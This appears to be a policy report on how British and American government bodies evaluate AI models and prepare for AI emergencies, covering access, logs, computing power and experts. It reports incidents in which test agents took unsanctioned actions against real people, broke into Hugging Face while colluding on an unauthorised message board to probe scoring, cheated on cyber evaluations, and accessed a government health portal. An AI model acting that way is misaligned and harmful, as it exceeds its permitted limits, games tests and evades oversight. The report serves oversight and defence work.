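5. The evaluators run the tests. They try different instructions and software tools to get the best performance they can, and keep the tasks they use for this tuning separate from the ones they score. Another AI model marks many of the answers, following a guide written by experts.
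6. Experts question the model themselves and look for ways around its safeguards. Sometimes the evaluators also run a trial in which one group of people uses the model and another uses only an internet search.
7. The evaluators report to the developer, which can fix the faults, and to the government.

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that the institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. They told OpenAI, which tried to fix the weakness and reported back.

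The institute sorts its tests into three tiers. A light, automated test takes one to two weeks, including checks and a report. If it finds something worrying, the institute runs a standard test, which involves more manual work and takes another one to two weeks. An elevated test, with full expert review, can take several weeks.

The institute usually has little time to test a model before the developer releases it, so it designs its experiments, has them reviewed and drafts the report before it receives the model. This habit would also be useful in an emergency.

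### Which steps an emergency would need

| Step | Needed in an emergency? | What would be different |
|---|---|---|
| Access agreement | Yes | There is no time to negotiate, and evaluators may need records from the running system as well as the model |
| Threat model | Yes | Evaluators start from a harm that has happened and work back to its cause |
| Task suite | Partly | Old tasks provide a comparison, but somebody must write new ones that reproduce the incident |
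| Versions with reduced safeguards | Often | They help to show whether the model or its filters failed |
| Test runs | Yes | Evaluators repeat a few tasks many times, within hours or days |
| Expert review | Yes | It needs people who know the systems under attack, such as hospital networks |
| Report | Yes | Ministers want a recommendation before the work is complete |

All seven steps would be of some use in an emergency, so routine and emergency work match more closely here than in most of the cases in earlier sections. But a pre-deployment test gives no practice in noticing that something has gone wrong in the outside world, finding the people affected, shutting down a system that customers depend on, or warning the public. Like the order to stop making seasonal flu vaccine, these tasks never come up in routine work.

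### The two bodies in late 2026

| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | Small, with recent departures |
| Money | £66 million a year, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 | About $10 million a year |
| Evaluations | Two years of tests by December 2025, with no total in its factsheet | More than 40 by May 2026 |
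| Legal basis | Voluntary cooperation; no regulatory power | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Publication | Frequent, though much of its research stays private | Halted by August 2026 |

The British budget and staff figures come from the AI Security Institute's description of itself, which also lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. Even with the larger budget, the British institute pays staff below senior leadership at most £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reports that many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

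The numbers of evaluations are hard to compare. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes tests before and after release but does not count them. The American figure comes from *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. That figure does not separate quick automated tests from long ones, and one long test may take more work than several quick ones.

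### The May agreements and Executive Order 14409

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced new agreements between the US centre and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements. The centre can evaluate the companies' models before and after release, and developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The centre can also work in classified facilities and draw on experts from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce.

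Those experts could serve as a reserve, since they already know the centre and its methods. NIST says the agreements are flexible enough to allow a rapid response to advances in AI. But in its announcement, NIST doesn't mention any duty to hand over a model in an emergency, or any deadline for doing so.

Four weeks later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full. The order told agencies to do two things within 60 days:

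- develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model";
- design a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, decides which models pass the threshold. NIST is only one of the bodies to be consulted, and the order does not mention the centre. The order also bars interpreting the section as authority to require a licence or permit.

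A White House official said the testing framework was ready by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Because the benchmark and its threshold are classified, outsiders cannot check them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody else can catch a mistake. It proposes that publicly funded research centres review the assessments, and acknowledges that this would take extra time.

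Thirty days could be too short to run light, standard and elevated tests one after another. By British timings from 2024, the light and standard tests together take two to four weeks, which would leave two to 16 days for an elevated test that takes several weeks. Evaluators can overlap the tiers, and they may have more time before the model's public release, because the 30 days end when trusted partners get it.

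The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to other gaps. Developers may decline to take part, or the definition of a covered model may be too narrow. The order also provides no new money, so the work could compete with the testing the agencies already do.

### April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and The New York Times reports that security experts cited them widely.

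Earlier routine work made those findings more useful. By March, the AI Security Institute had already tested seven models on two simulated computer networks it had built. It could therefore report that Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at attacks with many steps, according to its list of publications. One of its simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. An evaluator starting from scratch that week might have been able to describe what the model did, but not how much better it was than earlier models.

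This is good evidence that routine testing prepares a body to assess a new model quickly, but weaker evidence that it prepares one for emergencies. The six days are counted from the announcement, and testing may have begun earlier. Anthropic also cooperated and was keeping the model off the market, so the institute did not have to deal with a growing number of victims or an unwilling company.

### June 2026: two models withdrawn

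In June, the US government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos, on national security grounds. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the ban nearly three weeks later and said the company had addressed the government's concerns, according to the news outlet NDTV.

Somebody had to make two technical judgments in those weeks: whether the danger justified taking the models away from users, and whether Anthropic's changes had removed that danger. The second judgment is close to routine work, since evaluators can run the same tests on the model before and after the changes.

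Neither NDTV nor the Congressional Research Service identifies who supplied the technical assessment. The centre would have been an obvious choice, as it belongs to Lutnick's department and routinely evaluates models, but NDTV describes it as sidelined in some of the administration's biggest decisions on AI. The June case is evidence that governments need such judgments at short notice, but unless it becomes clear who did the work, it can't be used as evidence that routine testing supplied one.

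The ban may also affect future testing. Executive Order 14409 had just established that early access was voluntary and would not turn into a licence. After seeing two models disappear from the market in the same month, a company may hesitate to show its own model to the government, or it could equally conclude that early testing is the best way to avoid such a surprise. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress examine how the suspension affects companies' willingness to comply.

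### July 2026: an incident inside the institute

The third case began in the UK institute's own laboratory. Its staff were comparing an old simulated network with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. They had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure the most the models could do. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned and potentially harmful actions directed at real people and organisations.

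The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) and its later publications give this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | The unsanctioned activity begins |
| 28 July, morning | General security monitoring flags unusual data leaving a test system |
| Within minutes | The team running the evaluation starts to review what the agents have done |
| Within about an hour | Staff end every run, isolate the machines and cut internal access to the most capable models |
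| The following hours and days | Staff search all 122 runs with software and read them by hand |
| Before publication | The institute notifies GitHub, the software platform involved, and contacts other affected parties |
| 28 September | It publishes a new test that looks for similar behaviour in simulations |
| 1 October | It reports on changes to its security |
| 23 October | It publishes an analysis of why the main model acted as it did |

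The investigation found no resulting harm, but the institute acknowledges that in several cases only an alert member of the public prevented it.

Containment took only an hour after the alert, partly because the evaluation team routinely reads agents' records and could read these immediately. Detection was much slower. The activity had gone on for up to three days before general monitoring caught it, because the evaluation had no live monitoring of its own. A readiness test that measured only the time from alert to containment would have missed this delay.

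Containment was also easier than it would be in most emergencies. The institute owned the machines, had no customers to cut off and needed nobody's permission. A government that wanted to stop an agent running on a company's servers in another country would have none of these advantages.

The incident is also an example of drift. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and the setting had worked many times. The same setting became dangerous as models improved, and the institute concedes that it did not revisit its judgment quickly enough.

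The institute is building tighter network controls, and staff must justify internet access for each evaluation. It is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved as intended, because some instructions had wrongly implied that this was impossible. It is auditing past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is to review the incident, though the two had not agreed on the review's scope when the institute published its report.

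### Objections and replies

Developers largely decide when pre-deployment testing happens and what the testers see. The UK institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and it receives no information about how companies train their leading models.

Evaluators don't need to wait for a launch to prepare tasks or to test, as ordinary customers, models already on the market. The institute has also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar version of a model, which developers can provide sooner. Evaluators would still need access to a version with its safeguards off, and in an emergency a developer that fears a ban or a lawsuit may provide one more slowly than it did before a launch.

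A second objection is that pre-deployment tests measure what a model can do, whereas an emergency involves systems already in use. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. By then, another test of hacking ability would have helped very little, because website owners needed to know which systems were exposed and how to repair them.

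That work belongs mainly to cyber security agencies, and Executive Order 14409 separately requires a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws. Model testers can still help by checking which models can exploit a flaw, so that defenders know how long they have to repair it. They can also reproduce an agent's misconduct in a laboratory, as the UK institute did after July. Both bodies test models before and after release. Testing after release is probably the better preparation, because evaluators then work with the version people are using.

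Test scores can also mislead. In July 2026, the UK institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by the Associated Press, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Evaluators who check only that the booking is correct may miss a serious mistake along the way. Reading the full record of an agent's actions takes longer, but incident investigations require the same skill.

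Testing new models might also leave few staff free for an emergency. Suppose an institute has 100 testers and assigns 15 of them to each new model for three weeks. Twenty launches a year would take 900 person-weeks, about a fifth of what 100 people can do in 46 working weeks. But if six developers release models in the same three weeks, 90 testers will be busy and only ten will be free for an emergency. These numbers are invented, but companies do tend to respond to each other's launches with their own.

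An institute with a research programme has some protection against this, because some of its work can wait for a month. The UK institute published about 40 posts between February and October 2026, and many had nothing to do with a launch, such as a study of how the wording of a question affects a model's tendency to flatter the user. The US centre, with an eighth of the budget, presumably has much less such work to postpone. The tiers also help, because a manager can give a less worrying model a light test and keep the experts free. A few people should be exempt from launch work, like the protected core described in the previous section.

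The July incident is the best support for the last objection, that testing itself creates risk. Evaluators work with the most capable models and deliberately remove their protections. The Congressional Research Service adds that a government that collects sensitive details about models becomes a target for theft.

The institute replies that it exists to uncover such behaviour, and that it is better to find it in a test than after a wider release. This is reasonable, but the affected people had not agreed to take part in a test. Simulations without internet access would remove most of the danger, but they would be less realistic, and a model might behave differently if it recognised them as a test. The institute's compromise is to allow internet access only where staff can justify it and to watch the agents as they work. This seems sensible, but it makes each evaluation slower and more expensive,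 which leaves less spare capacity.

### Has routine work protected either body?

The two bodies do similar work, but their fortunes diverged in 2026.

The US centre lost two directors. Collin Burns left in April, less than a week after he started, and reports suggested that the administration had forced him out because he used to work at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the administration did not explain why. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

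In July, the centre and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre's public reports had stopped. In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

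By November, the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, according to two former officials cited in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others think the centre might gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

Carrying out more than 40 evaluations did not protect the centre's leadership or its freedom to publish. OpenAI, one of its users, asked policymakers to give it more money and support, but there is no sign yet that this worked. The centre's usefulness may have reduced its independence, because the White House wanted its expertise close by. The centre still has its budget, unlike California's mobile hospitals, which nobody used or funded. Its losses are closer to those at CDC in 2025 and 2026, when Congress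 kept funding programmes that the executive had left without staff.

An organisation that stops publishing also becomes harder to defend against closure in the longer run. Researchers, journalists and companies that used the centre's reports will find it harder to say what they would lose if it closed, and outsiders can no longer judge whether its tests are any good.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a package of AI measures on 24 October. AFP reports that the package includes an additional £120 million for the institute, almost twice its current annual budget, but does not give the period the money covers. The institute had disclosed an embarrassing incident of its own only weeks before and continued to publish about it that month.

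The funding increase came at a time of public alarm, after OpenAI and Anthropic models had been involved in several security incidents. The institute's record of useful work surely made it an obvious place to put the money, but may not fully explain the increase. California also bought its mobile hospitals during a scare, and cut them five years later. The institute has yet to go through a period when a chancellor is looking for savings and no AI model has been in the news.

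## Emergency access to AI models, computing power and experts

The extra £120 million will let the AI Security Institute hire more testers, but in an emergency they would also need resources that others control. Suppose an AI agent has broken into a hospital's records, and ministers want to know within three days whether other hospitals are at risk. The testers would need the model that the agent ran on, enough computing power to test it many times, the developer's logs of what the agent did, and experts cleared to see secret material. A company, another agency or a foreign government could delay access to any of these.

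### Levels of access to a model

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out what outside evaluators can see of a model at each level of access, and what could go wrong. RUSI, a British defence think tank, published the paper with support from Google. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and covers private evaluators, not government bodies.

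The paper describes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can only send the model requests and read its answers. With grey-box access, they can also see some of its inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to the words it might have written. White-box access includes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy.

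For an emergency, it is more useful to distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What evaluators can learn | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What any customer, including a criminal, can get the model to do | Someone finds a way around the safeguards, or trains a copy on the answers |
| Interface without safeguards | What the model can do once its filters fail | A thief with an evaluator's password can use the model at full strength |
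| Developer's logs | What the agent did, and sometimes why | Customers' data or details of known weaknesses leak |
| Weights | How the model works inside, without relying on the developer's servers | A thief gets a permanent copy |

Hurel and colleagues have no separate category for unfiltered models or developers' logs, so the risks in those two rows are adapted from similar kinds of access. They rate the danger of accidental exposure as high for evaluation results and the danger of theft as high for weights. They consider permission to change the weights the riskiest, because someone could plant a hidden fault that affects every later user. In 2023, the full weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto a public file-sharing network soon after Meta gave them to approved researchers.

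An unfiltered interface is probably the best choice for most emergencies. It lets evaluators see the model's full abilities while the weights stay with the developer. Evaluators can open an ordinary account in minutes, but they need the developer's help to get an unfiltered one.

Normal security rules could interfere with emergency access. Hurel and colleagues recommend passwords that expire automatically and checks for dormant evaluation accounts, because an intruder could use an old account unnoticed. Developers following this advice would close an account kept only for emergencies, because it sits unused. Regular testing helps because evaluators who log in every month have a reason to keep their account and would notice if it stopped working.

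The paper also recommends limiting how much evaluators can use a model and reviewing their requests for signs of copying. An urgent evaluation might send many thousands of requests overnight, which could look like an attempt to copy the model. The developer should therefore agree in advance on which accounts may exceed the limit.

### Voluntary agreements and European law

Under the voluntary agreements in Britain and the United States, governments usually get access to a model when a company plans to launch it, and the company can refuse or withdraw that access. NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements mentioned no deadline for providing access in an emergency.

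According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, OpenAI's representative told British MPs that the company would immediately investigate a warning from the AI Security Institute or the intelligence agencies, and could then pause the model's release or training. Anthropic's representative said it would take a model off the market if an agency presented convincing evidence of danger. Both warned that they do not always control models that other companies host. These promises do not cover giving testers access to a model, and without access the institute might struggle to produce the evidence Anthropic would require.

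The European Commission can demand access by law. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows its AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, on two grounds:

- The company's documents are not enough to establish whether it is obeying the law.
- The Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, which is a danger serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. An alert from its panel of independent scientists can prompt this.

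The Commission can ask for access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint outside experts to evaluate the model. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The procedure for getting access to a company's model was not designed for the first hours of an emergency. The AI Office must first consult a board of national representatives. The Commission then sends the company a written request that gives reasons and sets a deadline. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending the request. The Commission could set a short deadline, but a company that misses it will be fined only later, and evaluators will still not have the model.

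A voluntary agreement can be faster when the company wants to cooperate, but the EU's power is more useful when it does not. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". That access can include model versions without safeguards, but Hurel and colleagues point out that the code does not define what access is appropriate.

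### The dispute over British access in September 2026

Voluntary access can be unreliable. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only and did not give it to the UK institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials told the Financial Times they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

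ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade. De Zoete wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute spoke with Anthropic daily and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In a passage quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, he credited "trusted relationships" for the institute's access to models that represent big advances.

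On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

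The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham. He had met President Trump two days before the report and spent the week at the United Nations promoting the institute as a leader in AI safety, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

On 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said the government had worked with Washington and the developers for several weeks to "retain access". The talks included a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

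It is unclear how much access Britain had lost or regained. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* calls the outcome a reversal of a White House ban. But The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, and that Narayan did not list all the models under test. He named only one, a Google model, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His announcement therefore does not show that the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

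### Relying on another government's consent

The White House's reason for the delay would be even stronger in an emergency. If a new model could break into government computers, American officials would want to protect their own computers first, just when Britain would need the model most urgently.

The delay was also long for an emergency. Narayan's announcement came 18 days after the Politico report and almost six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1. In April, when Anthropic cooperated, the institute published its findings on Mythos Preview within six days of the model's announcement.

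Testing models as an ordinary customer is an unreliable fallback. In June, American restrictions barred foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ITPro reports. In July, the House of Commons' Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited such restrictions as a warning in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, said Britain risked losing access to critical technology "at the whim of its partners".

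A British law might help, but could not solve the problem alone. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of legal powers to obtain models among ten gaps in British AI policy. It also notes that most of the companies making the most advanced models are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model to British customers, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to anyone there. For the same reason, the Commission's powers would probably not cover a model kept off the European market. And if the US government forbade an American company to share a model that Britain or the EU demanded, the company would most likely obey the US government.

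An agreement between the two governments would deal with the problem more directly, for example by limiting the American review to 48 hours once either side declared an emergency. The American government could still break the agreement, but it would have to do so openly. Britain has something to offer in return, because its institute is larger than the American centre and the two have already assessed a Chinese model together. Narayan did not claim to have found a lasting solution, saying of reliance on another country's technology that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

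By the end of November, the British government was still asking AI companies to cooperate. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by the institute. He also told MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack that forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

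### Developers' logs

Evaluators can use a model to test what could have happened in an incident, but they need logs to establish what happened. A useful log records the instructions an agent received, each action it took and, where the developer keeps it, the reasoning the model wrote. Without logs, evaluators can sometimes reproduce a failure, but it may not be the one that occurred.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, illustrates the difference. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026 during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first said the agents had been looking for solutions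 to the test.

After an investigation, METR, the independent evaluator that is also due to review the UK institute's incident, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

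To count messages and judge motives, METR needed records of what the agents had written to each other, which it could not have obtained by testing the model from outside. No law entitled METR to these records, so it depended on OpenAI's willingness to share them. Its report came 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure, which is quick for an investigation of this size but far too slow for a minister deciding whether to shut something down. An emergency team would have to report early findings within days and correct them later.

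Sometimes nobody asks for logs because they don't know an incident has happened. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that an OpenAI agent gained access to files on an Australian government health portal in June, and that Australian officials did not disclose it until late September.

Mandatory reporting would give evaluators an earlier start. Under the EU's code of practice, companies promise to send a first report within two days of learning that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cyber security breach. The Commission can then demand more information under Article 91 of the AI Act. Britain plans to add rules on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The law or contract should also require the company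 to keep its logs, because many companies routinely delete old ones.

### Computing power

The AI Security Institute has priority access to the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers, and to Britain's programme for an even larger machine. This access helps most with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their leading models on servers that they own or rent, so the institute's use of those models depends on how much capacity the developer gives it.

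The institute has not explained what its priority means in an emergency. Its jobs could go to the front of the queue, which would help little if the jobs already running will take days. Or the operator could interrupt other users' jobs to free the machine at once (pre-emption). Without a written rule, an operator might hesitate to destroy a researcher's unfinished work.

In the 2000s, American researchers developed a model for prioritising urgent computing jobs. Their system, SPRUCE, gave approved users "right-of-way" tokens for work such as storm forecasts. Each supercomputer centre decided in advance whether a token would move a job up the queue or interrupt other work. During Covid, American laboratories, universities and companies pooled their computers for research on the virus. In 2021, a White House blueprint proposed a permanent National Strategic Computing Reserve.

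Evaluators need a lot of computing power partly because tests that use little of it can mislead. In July 2026, the institute warned that developers and policymakers may underestimate a model if they test it on a small budget, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Budgets are usually measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In its March study of simulated attacks, the institute found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved results by up to 59 percent.

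The hospital example gives an idea of what one urgent evaluation would need. Assume that:

- Evaluators have two of the three days for running tests, and need the rest to write tasks and read the results.
- They reproduce the attack in five tasks, and test the model before and after the developer's fix.
- They run each task 40 times on each version. In the institute's July incident, agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8 percent of runs. Behaviour that common has a 97 percent chance of appearing at least once in 40 runs.
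- An agent gets through 500 tokens a second, at an average price of $5 per million.

That makes 5 × 40 × 2, or 400 runs.

| | 10 million tokens per run | 100 million tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 4 billion | 40 billion |
| Cost | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Time for one run | 5.6 hours | 56 hours |
| Runs needed at the same time to finish in 48 hours | 50 | Cannot finish in time |

The speed and price are invented, but they show that money is unlikely to be the main constraint. With the smaller budget, the developer has to let the institute run 50 agents at once, at a combined 25,000 tokens a second. With the larger budget, even unlimited computing power would not help, because each run takes longer than two days. The evaluators would have to use the smaller budget and warn ministers that an attacker with more time might do better.

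If the model were open-weight, public computers could easily handle the load. If a server with eight chips processed 5,000 tokens a second, the institute would need 40 chips for the smaller test, less than 1 percent of the 5,448 in Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. A rule for interrupting other users might therefore seldom cause much disruption.

### Borrowing experts

The institute's testers know AI models, but they may not know hospital networks or how a particular developer builds its systems. Governments can borrow people who do. The slowest way is a secondment, in which someone works for the government for a fixed period while keeping their old job. Under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act, federal agencies can borrow staff from universities and some non-profit organisations for up to two years, and can extend this for two more. The Act does not cover employees of AI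 companies. A new secondment takes too long to arrange in an emergency, but former secondees already know the agency and could return quickly, much like graduates of the Epidemic Intelligence Service.

Cross-agency task forces can work faster because their members are already government employees, and many have clearance. The American TRAINS Taskforce includes experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments. But each department can recall its own people, and a cyberattack would keep many of them busy in their own departments. In October, Narayan said that Britain's digital ministry, its National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute would jointly develop ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. The three bodies will need to agree in advance which experts each can count on. Burnham's offer in November to open the institute's expertise to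 other countries could increase demand for the same people.

A reserve corps would let the government call on experts who work elsewhere. In 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed a National Reserve Digital Corps, whose civilian members would work for the government for at least 38 days a year. That minimum matches the military reservist's one weekend a month and two weeks a year. Bills to create a similar corps failed in two successive Congresses. The idea is still attractive for a body like the UK institute, which cannot match AI companies' pay but might be able to borrow their staff for a few weeks.

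Those staff would have conflicts of interest. An OpenAI engineer should not judge whether an OpenAI model is safe, and Anthropic may not want that engineer to see its logs. The US Army accepted some of this risk in 2025, when it made four technology executives part-time reserve officers, including one from OpenAI and one from Meta. A roster for AI emergencies would need enough people from different companies, universities and independent evaluators that some would have no conflict, whichever developer was involved. The Commission's scientific panel, which can have up to 60 independent experts, avoids part of the problem by excluding people who work for AI developers.

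The EU's Cybersecurity Reserve is the closest working example. With a budget of about €36 million over three years, the EU pays private security firms in advance to help governments and critical services during large cyberattacks. If nobody needs emergency help, customers can use the prepaid hours for preventive work, such as testing their systems for weaknesses. This gives the firms regular practice with organisations they may later have to help in an emergency. A similar contract for AI could pay outside evaluators to help with routine model tests and switch to emergency work when needed.

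Experts also need security clearance before the emergency, because thorough vetting normally takes months. The American process for measuring models' hacking abilities is classified, so an outside expert without clearance could not compare a new result with the official threshold. A government could vet everyone on the roster in advance, but it would have to renew the checks, and some members will still lose their clearance or change jobs. An employer can also refuse to release someone at the last moment, unless a contract or a law like the one protecting military reservists prevents it.

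## A worked readiness plan for a government AI evaluation body

Models, logs, computing power and outside experts help an evaluation body only if it has staff free to use them. The plan below is for a hypothetical government body with 100 technical staff, and its staffing numbers are assumptions. The emergency tasks draw on proposals that governments and researchers published in 2025 and 2026.

### What governments and researchers have proposed

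China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security as a possible disaster alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, according to The Strategist, an Australian think tank's website. Chinese guidelines also set severity levels for AI incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that China handles AI emergencies in the same four phases as natural disasters: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

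In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) told a NIST workshop of more than 400 people in May 2026 that the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to existing incident response standards. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants warned that cutting off one machine may not stop an agent that can reach many services. They also expected incidents to be hard to reproduce, because a model can behave differently each time. NIST plans new guidance, but its road map sets no deadlines, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

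In October 2026, NIST set out ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which it published jointly with the NSA and CISA. (CISA is the US cyber security agency, and "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The guidance defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break their operator's limits, and a near-miss as an event that could easily have become one. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, so they also suit a government body whose own test agents might escape.

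Researchers have concentrated on reporting and escalation. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) borrows from US rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. Companies would define in advance what counts as an incident and promptly notify a government agency when one occurred. Apollo Research (2025) explains that the agency could then investigate the cause, with some access to the model's inner workings, and recommend changes to the company's procedures. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

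Other proposals concern legal powers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants ministers to be able to direct AI companies and restrict access to models in a crisis, according to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that ignored a shutdown order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

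The British government's plans of October 2026 were vaguer. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told ITPro that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

### Five emergency tasks

A minister with the power to shut down a model still needs to know whether to use that power. The evaluation body would have to answer that question and four related ones, and its routine work prepares it better for some parts of the job than for others.

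| Emergency task | Routine work that exercises it | Gap left | Drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge within days whether a released or stolen model has a dangerous capability | Pre-deployment tests | No notice, no help from the developer, and perhaps a copy that someone has altered | Give a team a secretly modified open-weight model and 72 hours |
| Reconstruct an agent incident from logs | Investigations of small incidents | Another organisation's records, with parts missing | Stage an incident in a simulation, delete some of the logs, and compare the team's account with what happened |
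| Check a developer's fix | Retests of safeguards | An unfamiliar fault and strong pressure to approve | Supply two repaired versions, one of which blocks only the known example |
| Monitor spread and recurrence | Post-deployment monitoring | Victims who do not know what has happened to them | Have a hospital or cloud company send a dummy report, and time its arrival at the duty desk |
| Brief ministers | Regular trend reports | Hours to write instead of months, and a recommendation on weak evidence | Demand a briefing at six hours' notice, and later check how well its stated confidence held up |

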